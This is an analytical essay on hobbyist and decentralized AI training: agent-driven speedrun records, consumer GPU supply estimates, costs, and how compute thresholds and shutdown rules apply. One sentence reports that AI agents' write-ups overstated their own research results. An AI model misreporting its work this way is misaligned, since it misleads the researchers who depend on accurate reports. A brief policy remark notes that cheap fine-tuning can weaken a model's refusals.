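AI agents have shown little originality. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs. METR similarly considers the four speedrun records that credit an AI agent to be real but fairly shallow improvements, though it adds that many recent human records were no deeper. *Aster* (2026), for example, describes an agent that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by making the code use memory more efficiently. Another agent found a setting that the compiled program had been ignoring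 for months.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested more directly whether AI agents can invent training techniques. The agents had to find one as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. That technique was published in January 2026, and the agents hadn't seen it. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 percent. The agents' write-ups overstated these results.

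Claude Fable 5 therefore closed most of the gap in one test and almost none in the other. The most likely explanation is that an agent can make progress on the speedrun by tuning and combining ideas it already knows, and it gets a precise score after every attempt. The Epoch AI test covered only one technique, so the 2 percent result is weak evidence about invention in general. But volunteers who pooled such agents today would probably get many small refinements and few inventions as significant as Muon.

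### Do small discoveries work in large models?

At the record of early 2025, a speedrun took about

6 × (124 × 10⁶) × (0.73 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

while Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is ten million times as much. Jordan tested a much smaller jump. He applied the October 2024 version to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times the contest's size, and matched the larger GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code. That is 2.5 times cheaper. On the small model, the same version was more than three times as fast as Karpathy's, so most of the gain survived, though the two tests measured different things.

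The evidence on Muon alone is mixed. Moonshot reported in 2025 that Muon needed only about half as much computation as AdamW. The same year, Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford compared optimizers after carefully tuning each one. The best, including Muon, were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion. Some of the larger claims probably come from comparisons with poorly tuned AdamW. But Moonshot used Muon to train a trillion-parameter model and had good reason to drop it if it didn't help, so a modest gain at that scale seems more likely than none.

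A small contest can also miss methods that would help a large model. The Yale students rejected several optimizers that keep slow running averages, one of them over tens of thousands of steps. A run of fewer than 1,500 steps is too short to measure the benefit of these optimizers.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) suggests that small experiments understate much of the most important progress. An earlier estimate was that training efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and surveyed the rest, and could explain less than a 100-fold gain, or about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the difference came from the switch to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Their advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computation,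 so experiments on small models greatly understate it.

Other estimates for small models are similar. METR cites two analyses that found the computation needed to train GPT-2 fell 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Karpathy's figure is higher, but it includes the effect of cheaper and faster chips. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he calculates that the cost of training a model at GPT-2's level fell from $43,000 in 2019 to $73, or 2.5-fold a year. He credits the speedrun with many of nanochat's latest gains. The speedrun record has improved about 1.8-fold a year since January 2025, by which time entrants had already adopted most of the methods that were easy to import.

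Even a modest gain could noticeably shorten the lag between open-weight and closed models. Suppose the effective computation behind the best models grows tenfold a year, counting both better methods and more chips. A method that halves the computation needed for training is then worth 3.6 months of progress, about as much as the whole lag. But it shortens the lag by that much only if closed laboratories don't use it too, and they follow such work closely. OpenAI hired Jordan soon after he published Muon, and in spring 2026 it offered $1 million in computing credits to entrants in a similar contest of its own.

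A public discovery narrows open models' lag behind closed ones mainly when closed laboratories already have something as good in secret, because then only open developers gain from it. This may happen fairly often, since laboratories publish little about their training, but for the same reason outsiders can't tell which discoveries are new to everyone.

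## How much computing power hobbyists could supply

Better training methods reduce the computation a model needs, but anyone who wants to pre-train one over the internet still has to find the machines. For a network of home graphics cards, the amount of useful computation in a run is

FLOP = cards in use × share that join × rated speed × time running × utilization

The last term was measured at 24 percent in the Pluralis-8B run. The other four are partly guesses, although past projects show what values are realistic.

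### From graphics cards to FLOP

The startup FAR Labs, which wants to pay people for the use of their graphics cards, says 3 billion of them are idle, according to HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI*. Anderson counted only about two billion desktop and laptop computers in 2019, so the FAR Labs figure presumably includes many chips too weak for training. A guess of 100 million recent gaming cards, one for every twenty of those computers, seems more reasonable. The estimate below uses a range of 50 to 150 million.

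The evidence on how many graphics cards a project can attract is better than the evidence on what share of owners join. Folding@home had roughly 10,000 regular users in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports that Salad, a company that pays gamers for computing time, lists more than 60,000 consumer cards active each day. At the height of the pandemic, Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics cards. These figures are reasonable low, middle and high cases, and they imply that between one in 5,000 and one in 500 owners takes part.

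Speed per card varies less. An RTX 4090 is rated at about 165 trillion FLOP per second, a sixth of an H100's speed, and the older RTX 3090 at about 70 trillion. In *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Basu (2026) sorted by speed 8,012 machines on the network of Pearl, a cryptocurrency that pays people to multiply matrices. The median machine was about as fast as an RTX 3090. An average of 100 trillion FLOP per second allows for some faster cards.

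Most people also want to use their computers. FAR Labs promises to stop its work as soon as the owner returns, and other schemes for home machines would probably have to do the same. In the middle case, each card therefore runs 12 hours a day.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable cards in use | 50 million | 100 million | 150 million |
| Share that join | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.2% |
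| Cards taking part | 10,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Rated speed per card (trillion FLOP per second) | 70 | 100 | 165 |
| Hours per day | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Utilization | 20% | 24% | 36% |
| FLOP in 100 days | 4 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| H100s that could do the same work | 120 | 1,800 | 37,000 |

The low utilization figure is roughly that of the contributors' stages in the Pluralis-8B run, and the high figure is roughly that of Pluralis's own stages. The last row assumes that the H100s run nonstop at 40 percent utilization.

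The middle case is about as much computing as Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest open-weight models at the start of 2026. The low case is a little less than was used to train Covenant-72B. The high case needs everything to go right at once, including a crowd as large as Folding@home's at its pandemic peak that stays for 100 days, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

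Of the five assumptions, the share of owners who join affects the estimate most. It differs tenfold between the low and high cases, while the number of capable cards differs threefold and the others differ about twofold. Its real range is probably wider. If 5 percent of owners joined, as Anderson thought possible, 100 million cards would yield 5 million, but no project has come close to that.

Hobbyists therefore own a great deal of computing power. If the average gaming card is half as fast as the ones in the middle case, 100 million of them have the combined rated speed of 5 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of specialized AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. But in the middle case, a training project would get to use less than a tenth of a percent of the hobbyists' cards.

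### What memory and upload speed do to the pool

Most of these cards couldn't help pre-train a large model, because the software doesn't suit them. Pluralis required 24 GB of graphics memory, but 42 percent of the machines in Basu's sample were in two speed classes typical of gaming cards with 16 GB or less. The other classes contained a mixture of cards, and the sample came from Pearl's largest miners, who are likely to have better cards than ordinary gamers. A generous guess is that one in five volunteers would have enough memory.

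A slow upload rules out more of them. While designing Agora, Avraham and colleagues simulated nodes with connections of 50, 100 and 200 megabits per second in each direction. At the two lower speeds, which are closer to a typical home upload, nodes failed noticeably more often to finish averaging weights. They still received nearly all of the averaged values, so a slower connection might be tolerable, but these were idealized tests with steady connections. Even in the real run, which had stricter entry requirements, nodes with fast cards and slow connections spent 1.5 to 2 times as long waiting for data as computing, so a faster card doesn't help them much.

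If half of the cards with enough memory also have a good enough connection, one volunteer in ten remains. Cards with 24 GB are usually faster than average, which makes up for some of the loss, so the table uses the RTX 4090's speed in all three cases.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cards that meet the requirements | 1,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| FLOP in 100 days | 1 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

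The middle case is now about twice the computing power used to train Covenant-72B and less than half of what is needed for the model that Open Athena began training in September 2026. The high case is about twice the computing power used to train Kimi K2.5.

These figures are still optimistic. They leave out Pluralis's requirement of 80 GB of main memory and the extra computation that averaging many copies takes. Also, 6,000 cards running for half the day would contribute less than 3,000 running continuously, because Agora's warm-up takes almost seven hours. If every card left and rejoined once a day, only five of its 12 hours would be useful, and the middle case would drop to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than the computation used to train Covenant-72B.

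Better software could recover some of this. A shorter warm-up would help a lot, and so would splitting the pipeline into more stages, each small enough to fit on a 12 GB card, though every extra stage adds delay. Cards that can't take part in pre-training could still produce rollouts with smaller models, test merged models or run small training experiments, where memory and uploads matter less. The larger pool in the first table is more relevant to those tasks.

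### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI forecast how far training over the internet could grow. The forecast covers all decentralized training, including runs on networks of data-center servers as well as hobbyists' computers. Since 2020, the compute used in the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold, or about 20-fold a year, while training compute at the frontier had grown about fivefold a year.

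If both trends continue, decentralized training gains a factor of four every year. The time it needs to catch up is

years = ln(gap) / ln(20 / 5)

where the gap is the largest frontier run divided by the largest decentralized one. Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is about 1,700 times as large as Consilience, which gives 5.4 years. Epoch AI says five and a half, so decentralized runs would not catch up this decade.

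However, the 20-fold growth rate is measured from a very small starting point. Part of the growth came from replacing the mixed hardware behind early projects like sahajBERT with data-center servers, a change that greatly increases computing power but can happen only once.

Epoch AI therefore also estimated limits on growth, basing the lower limit on the Folding@home network and the upper one on Bitcoin's. It concluded that decentralized networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large and, by training for longer, could produce models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It thought rapid growth could last another three to six years. That seems too long for growth of 20-fold a year, which would reach the 50-fold limit in 1.3 years and the 5,000-fold limit in 2.8. On Epoch AI's own figures, the trend would probably end well before decentralized training caught up.

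### Folding@home and Bitcoin as guides

Epoch AI's calculation for a network like Folding@home is

2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second × 100 days ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This calculation treats the whole peak speed as useful training arithmetic. At the 24 percent utilization of the Pluralis-8B run, the total would be 5 × 10²⁴. Zimmerman and colleagues' more cautious estimate of the network's speed would lower it to 2 × 10²⁴. The network also didn't stay near its peak for long.

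A larger error in the other direction makes Epoch AI's figure too low. Folding@home's speed in 2020 came from cards of that time and earlier doing ordinary arithmetic. Training uses less precise arithmetic, for which recent cards have special circuits. A 100-day run on 280,000 cards, each capable of 100 trillion FLOP per second and running nonstop at 24 percent utilization, would come to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost three times Epoch AI's figure. The number of people who joined Folding@home is therefore a better guide than the network's speed, which goes out of date as cards improve.

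The room for growth also depends on which network is compared with Folding@home. Epoch AI put Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and Folding@home's peak is less than three times that. But the 17 or so servers that trained Covenant-72B at any one time had a combined rating of about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and did roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP of useful work per second. Folding@home's peak is about 34 times that useful rate, close to Epoch AI's factor of 30. If Folding@home also ran at the servers' 24 percent utilization, the factor would be about 8.

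Epoch AI estimates that the Bitcoin network's mining capacity would cost close to $30 billion to build. Spent on AI hardware instead, that money would pay for a data center drawing about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin miners compete for new coins by trying to solve a numerical puzzle, and together they make about 943 exahashes per second (an exahash is 10¹⁸ guesses). Epoch AI multiplied that speed by $30 million, which the mining company IREN gives as the cost of one exahash per second. About $19 million of this is for mining machines and $11 million is for the site and its power supply.

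Bitcoin's machines can't train AI models because their chips do only one calculation. The comparison shows how much investment a network with no central owner can attract if it pays well enough, which supports the idea that decentralized training could become very large. It is still a poor guide to what hobbyists might do, because IREN's figures describe large industrial sites, where cheap electricity matters far more than a spare gaming card. Bitcoin also pays its miners in something they can sell, while a model that everyone can download for free brings in no money by itself.

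### The forecast a year later

Growth in decentralized training has slowed since Epoch AI's forecast. INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, used 6 × 10²² FLOP, and Covenant-72B, from March 2026, used 4.8 × 10²³. That is an eightfold increase in about 16 months, or a little under fivefold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and a single large project next year could change this estimate. But Epoch AI expected the frontier to grow at the same rate, so decentralized training would never catch up if this rate held.

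Progress looks slower among runs that used a substantial number of gaming cards. Pluralis-8B used only half as much computation as INTELLECT-1 did about a year and a half earlier, although Pluralis could have used more by admitting more contributors.

Frontier models have also turned out to need less computing power than it seemed. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so this is much better evidence than outside estimates such as the one for Grok 4. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest models, such as Claude Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers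 only "most" models.

The table shows the time needed to catch up with the frontier from March 2026, starting from Covenant-72B. The gap in training compute is about 1,000-fold if the frontier is at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 200-fold if it is at 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly growth, decentralized | Yearly growth, frontier | Frontier at 5 × 10²⁶ | Frontier at 10²⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20-fold | 5-fold | 5.0 years | 3.9 years |
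| 5-fold | 5-fold | Never | Never |
| 5-fold | 2-fold | 7.6 years | 5.8 years |

The third row is hypothetical. Kaplan's figure is far below the estimate for Grok 4, a model from 2025, which may mean that the compute behind leading models is growing more slowly than fivefold a year. Alternatively, the estimate for Grok 4 may have been too high, or Anthropic may need less compute than its competitors.

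In the most favorable case, decentralized training would catch up with the frontier in early 2030, contradicting Epoch AI's conclusion about this decade. But a frontier training run would by then use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 16 times the run that Epoch AI thought a network of Bitcoin's size could manage and almost 400 times the high estimate for home graphics cards. At the frontier's current growth rate of fivefold a year, hobbyists would run out of cards long before they caught up, so they have a chance only if that growth nearly stops.

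If it did stop at 10²⁶, the high case in the first table would slightly exceed that figure, but would fall to about an eighth of it after allowing for memory and uploads. Even a run of equal size would probably produce a weaker model. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. Volunteers who know only the published methods would need more computation to get the same result.

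The Decentralization Research Center, which generally favors alternatives to concentrated AI, reached a similar view in October 2026. Based on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards, it found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist for everything else.

### Electricity at home and in data centers

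People who donate computing power pay for the electricity. A computer with an RTX 4090 might draw 550 watts while training. Running it 12 hours a day for 100 days would use 660 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $132 at an assumed price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Plenty of people spend that much on a hobby, but it is a lot to ask of 60,000 people at once, especially for a model that may be worse than the ones companies give away.

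A data center gets far more from each unit of electricity. Suppose an H100 draws 1,400 watts, including its share of the server and cooling, and the operator pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, with 24 percent utilization at home and 40 percent in the data center, the costs are approximately

home cards: 3.9 million kWh × $0.20 ≈ $770,000

data center: 0.97 million kWh × $0.08 ≈ $78,000

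The electricity for the same work costs about ten times as much at home. The hardware and how fully it is used account for a factor of four, and the price of electricity accounts for the rest, so cheaper home electricity wouldn't close the gap.

Electricity is a small part of a data center's costs, however. The same run would take about 690,000 H100-hours, which would cost $2.1 million to rent at $3 an hour. A volunteer network could therefore be cheaper overall as long as people lend their cards for free, since they already bought them to play games.

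The advantage disappears when owners want a return on their hardware. Basu recorded prices on the rental marketplace vast.ai on May 31, 2026. The median price was $0.94 an hour for an RTX 4090 and $4.18 for an H100. Matching an H100's rated speed takes about six RTX 4090s, which would cost $5.64 an hour. The H100 was an even better value at the cheapest offers, which were $0.40 for an RTX 4090 and $1.47 for an H100. The comparison is a little unfair because demand from Pearl miners had just pushed up prices for the cheaper gaming cards. But gaming cards also have less memory and lower utilization over the internet, so an organizer with money to spend would nearly always do better to rent data-center chips.

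### What a reward can buy

Pearl shows how quickly money can bring gaming cards together. Its mining software became public in May 2026. By the end of the month, Basu estimates, the network had the equivalent of 320,000 graphics cards and was drawing 112 megawatts. That is 350 watts per card, the rated power of an RTX 3090. Many of the actual cards were faster than a 3090, so there were probably fewer of them, perhaps 160,000. Even so, the number approached Folding@home's peak, which was reached when volunteers donated computing power for pandemic research.

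None of that computing power went into AI. Pearl's promoters said that mining would run AI models and secure the currency at the same time. But the network checks only that a miner multiplied two matrices correctly, and miners choose the matrices. Basu wrote a mining program that filled them with random numbers, and the network accepted its results. The most popular mining program appeared to do the same. Running a real model alongside would slow mining by an estimated 10 to 30 percent, which would reduce a miner's earnings.

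Paying for training is harder because organizers have to check that the work is useful as well as correct. Checks such as Gauntlet and TOPLOC seem to work well enough for moderate numbers of participants, but a large reward would give thousands of people a reason to look for ways around them.

Pearl's rewards were also expensive. At Basu's price of $0.76 per coin, the network paid miners about $1.63 million a day, or $163 million over 100 days. If all the cards had trained a model at 24 percent utilization, they could have supplied roughly 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. The same money would have rented about 23,000 H100s at $3 an hour, enough to supply 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Pearl could pay this much because people were buying the coin, whose price went from $0.30 to $1.70 and back to $0.61 within ten days. An open-model project would have to find buyers for its own token or someone to pay in ordinary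 money.

Participants in Covenant-72B faced similar uncertainty, since Bittensor also paid them in a cryptocurrency whose price could fall suddenly. Contributors who join for the money will leave when the reward no longer covers their costs. Volunteers get bored, but a price drop doesn't give them all a reason to leave at once.

### Gamers or professional operators

Most schemes that pay gamers sell inference, the running of finished models for customers. Tom's Hardware describes two startups entering this market in September 2026, FAR Labs and Evolving Edge. Both plan to run fairly small open models, and neither has shown that it can make money. FAR Labs pays by the number of tokens a card processes, which favors owners of fast cards. HackerNoon's *FAR Labs launches distributed compute network for AI inference* mentions that the company also accepts workstations and small servers.

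Such earnings can fall quickly because home machines compete with data centers. Earnings on Darkbloom, a network that runs AI models on people's Macs, dropped to $1.23 a day as the price of AI output declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference*. Macs use relatively little power, but a gaming computer drawing 550 watts around the clock would use $2.64 of electricity a day at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than twice those earnings.

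Salad shows that some gamers respond to small payments. TechRadar's *PC gamers invited to build the world's largest supercomputer*, an older article from when the company was expanding beyond cryptocurrency mining, reported that more than 250,000 people had enrolled. Enrollment has presumably grown since then, so Salad's current 60,000 daily cards suggest that most people who sign up aren't active on a typical day. Salad is still the best evidence that an ordinary payment scheme can keep tens of thousands of home cards available without an emergency or speculative boom.

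Larger rewards seem to attract professional operators. Basu classified 8,012 machines from the 15 largest accounts in one mining pool, an average of more than 500 per account, which is far more than a hobbyist is likely to keep at home. Basu chose the largest accounts, and some may combine machines from many people, so this doesn't show that small miners are rare. By a rough calculation from the machines' speeds, these 15 accounts supplied about 5 percent of the whole network. About 96 percent of the machines were in speed classes typical of gaming cards, so a network can consist almost entirely of consumer hardware and still depend heavily on professional operators.

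Hobbyists have one advantage in these markets, which is that those who already own a card pay only for its electricity. Basu estimated that mining with an RTX 3090 earned about 20 cents an hour. Renting the card cost about the same, but an owner would have paid only about 7 cents an hour for electricity. Real earnings may be lower than this estimate, since Basu paid $5.70 to rent several RTX 3090s for about eight hours and received a payout worth less than a dollar. An operator with cheap electricity and secondhand cards also has most of the hobbyist's advantage, on a much larger scale.

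Some companies now want to put professional hardware in people's homes. Ars Technica's *The newest AI boom pitch* (2026) reports that SPAN, a San Francisco startup, plans to install small computing centers beside new houses and offer the residents subsidized electricity and internet access in return. The company planned a trial with 100 homes in 2026. Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?* reports that each unit contains 16 professional Nvidia cards. If each card is about half as fast as an H100, the 100 homes would together have the rated speed of 800 H100s, about as many as Open Athena's run needs. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey questions whether this approach can compete with the economies of scale of ordinary data centers. If it can, a lot of AI computing could take place in people's homes without any hobbyists deciding what to train.

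## What distributed training means for compute governance

Governments that want to oversee the most powerful AI models often start with the hardware, an approach known as compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons for this approach. Large training clusters are easy to detect because they contain thousands of specialized chips and use as much electricity as a town. Regulators can count chips and FLOP much more easily than they can measure the quality of a dataset or an algorithm. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, which isn't possible with ideas that have already been published. And only a few companies make the chips or own enough of them to train a leading model.

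Training over the internet weakens some of these reasons. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs at well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use. Spreading a run across many homes wouldn't reduce its FLOP, but inspectors couldn't find it by looking for a large building. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for monitoring AI therefore depend on internet training staying far behind the frontier.

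### The thresholds and where internet-trained models fall

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties on a model's developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce the risks. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A recent amendment postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change this enforcement date, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

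The Commission's guidelines also set a much lower threshold. A model normally counts as "general-purpose AI" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider, the person or organization legally responsible for it, must document the model and respect copyright law. The Act waives much of the documentation requirement for open-source models below the higher threshold.

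California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it sets rules for reporting serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way for the state to collect evidence while AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. In Congress, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act also used the 10²⁶ threshold, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

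The table compares these lines with Covenant-72B, the largest of the internet-trained models described earlier, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Covenant-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, general-purpose AI | 10²³ | In force | 5 times above |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | In force | 20 times below |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | 200 times below |
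| FRONTIER Act, July version | 10²⁶ | Proposed, since revised | 200 times below |

If the largest training runs conducted over the internet keep growing about fivefold a year, as they did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, they will pass 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2028 and 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2029. Runs that large would probably use data-center chips. Home graphics cards could reach 10²⁵ FLOP only if supply were close to the most optimistic estimate.

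Hobbyists could reach the 10²³ threshold, though. CrowdGPT's small model would pass it if volunteers trained it on as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen3-0.6B. If the project then offered the model in Europe, it would have some paperwork to do but would not take on the duties for systemic risk.

Some strong company models also fall below the higher thresholds, which is a bigger problem for those thresholds than volunteer projects are. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. They aren't necessarily exempt, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Kaplan reported that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so they wouldn't count as frontier models under SB 53.

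Lowering the threshold has costs too. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would have set the line for frontier models at 10²⁵. The investor David Sacks objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. A rough calculation gives this objection some support. At 40 percent utilization and $3 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs

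10²⁵ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million H100-hours ≈ $21 million

while a run of 10²⁶ costs about $210 million. Many startups can raise $21 million.

Better training methods also make a fixed threshold less useful each year. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 2.5 each year, then in about six years an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take no more than Covenant-72B used. If the largest training runs over the internet also grow fivefold a year, they could reach that ability in about two years. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let officials raise its thresholds by regulation, but its summary mentions no power to lower them.

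### Does internet training spread dangerous abilities?

Kryś and colleagues discuss three concerns that apply especially to training by communities: dangerous abilities could spread, a network might be impossible to shut down, and there might be no one responsible for it. They use "distributed" for one organization training across its own sites and "decentralized" for community projects with no central coordinator. No training system was fully decentralized in that sense when they wrote, and every large run since has had an organizer.

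They recommend judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people could do anyway, and take no position on whether it is good or bad overall. By this standard, pre-training by hobbyists adds almost no risk at present. Covenant-72B was only about as good as a free model from 2023, so someone who wanted help with a cyberattack would do much better to download a recent company model.

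Well-funded groups are a more serious possibility, but they don't need the internet to train a model. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent startups in decentralized AI had raised about $145 million. By the calculation above, that would rent enough H100s in ordinary data centers for a run of roughly 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the European threshold. Pooling machines might let such a group use hardware that partners already own, but the size of the model it can train depends more on its funding than on how far apart its chips are.

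The concern would grow if companies stopped publishing weights, as Kryś and colleagues note. Pooled training could then become the main source of new open models. If the compute used in internet training runs grew fivefold a year from Covenant-72B's level, it would not match the estimated compute behind Kimi K2.5, a January 2026 model, until autumn 2027. People would still have Kimi K2.5 and every open model released since, so the early pooled runs would add little to what people could already do with open models.

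### Can anyone shut down a network?

Some researchers want governments to be able to stop the training or use of a model that turns out to be dangerous. Kryś and colleagues worry that a true peer-to-peer network, in which the nodes coordinate themselves, would give governments no obvious place to intervene.

The runs so far have depended on a few central machines, such as those running Pluralis's first and last stages, Prime Intellect's training cluster for INTELLECT-2 or the validator for Covenant-72B, which makes them fairly easy to stop. A volunteer project that copied any of these designs would have a similar weakness, and a hobbyist organizer has little reason to fix it because doing without a coordinator takes extra work.

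A well-funded network could have such a reason, especially if it pays participants through a blockchain. Bittensor carried on after Covenant AI left, but that doesn't prove that a network could survive a government's attempt to stop it. A network that splits a model so that no participant holds all of it might be easier to stop, because the model needs at least one working copy of every part.

Stopping the use of a finished open-weight model is much harder, however it was trained. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An open-weight developer that received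 the same order could take down its download page, but copies on other people's machines would keep working.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the same difficulty. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. A developer can't do that for a model running on a stranger's computer.

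Kryś and colleagues see one remaining point of control, the specialized hardware needed to run a large model for many users. This hardware is usually in data centers, and governments can approach the owners. That could help limit mass use of the strongest open-weight models, but it would do less to stop a small group that needs only one copy, since a single server with eight data-center chips can run some very capable models. No practical rule could prevent hobbyists from running small models on one gaming card.

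### Who is responsible?

Regulators need someone to send questions, orders and fines to. The internet-trained models so far have each had an obvious candidate, because Prime Intellect, Covenant AI and Pluralis all put their names on their models and published papers about them.

European guidance already covers this kind of project. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, if several people or organizations develop a general-purpose model together, the provider is typically the coordinator, though it may sometimes be the group itself. The coordinator can estimate the training compute from the model's size and the amount of training text, without knowing what hardware each participant used. Under these rules, Covenant AI would probably be the provider of Covenant-72B in Europe, and the 70 or so participants would not each have to file documents about it.

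The coordinator is harder to identify in the Teutonic competition, in which each winning submission becomes the next starting point. After a hundred rounds, a hundred people might have contributed to the model, and the organizer might have done no training. The most sensible reading is that the organizer is the coordinator, because the organizer sets the rules and chooses the winners. But if software on a blockchain ran the competition automatically, it might be unclear whether anyone qualified as the coordinator.

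Hobbyists' merged models raise the same problem on a smaller scale and without any funding. A merged model can derive from a dozen fine-tunes by people who have never met, some of whom have deleted their accounts. This hardly matters for most merged models, since few people use them. If one did cause serious harm, investigators could identify who had used it more easily than who had introduced the dangerous behavior.

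### Small runs and cheap modifications

Hobbyists' training runs are so small that regulators can reasonably ignore them when setting thresholds for dangerous models. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, by the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz in Transformer, considers professional hardware. It calls fears about decentralized training overstated because only around a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of computing.

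Kryś and colleagues also expect compute to stay important. Training methods that need less communication still need as many chips, and the largest companies can adopt any method that works. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning might change this, since it is easier to spread over many sites. Prime Intellect's return to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3 suggests that this advantage hasn't yet made scattered machines the better choice.

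The argument from size works for pre-training but not for fine-tuning. Training s1 took seven H100-hours, or at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and nearly doubled its base model's score on competition mathematics. That is 400,000 times below the European threshold for systemic risk. People can use just as little compute to weaken a model's refusals or make it better at one harmful task. Any threshold low enough to catch this would also cover ordinary student projects, because an RTX 4090 can do that much arithmetic in about two days.

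Fine-tuning won't make a weak base model strong overall, but it can add a narrow skill, which might be all someone needs to do harm. The danger from hobbyist fine-tuning therefore depends mainly on which models companies release and how easily others can undo the safeguards in those models.

Epoch AI expects decentralized projects to limit which models governments can effectively regulate, if enforcement relies on training happening in large data centers. This warning applies to fine-tuning as well as pre-training, because fine-tuning at home already falls outside that kind of enforcement.

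### How the law treats people who modify models

Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. Even then, their duties cover only the modification.

For Kimi K2.5, a third of the estimated training compute is 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four times what it took to train Covenant-72B from scratch. A hobbyist would need roughly 150 years on one H100 to reach it. If modifiers don't know the original figure and can't estimate it, Freshfields explains, they should compare their own compute with a third of a threshold instead:

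model with systemic risk: 10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

other general-purpose model: 10²³ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²² FLOP

Even the lower figure is over a thousand times what s1 used, and slightly more than the whole Pluralis-8B run.

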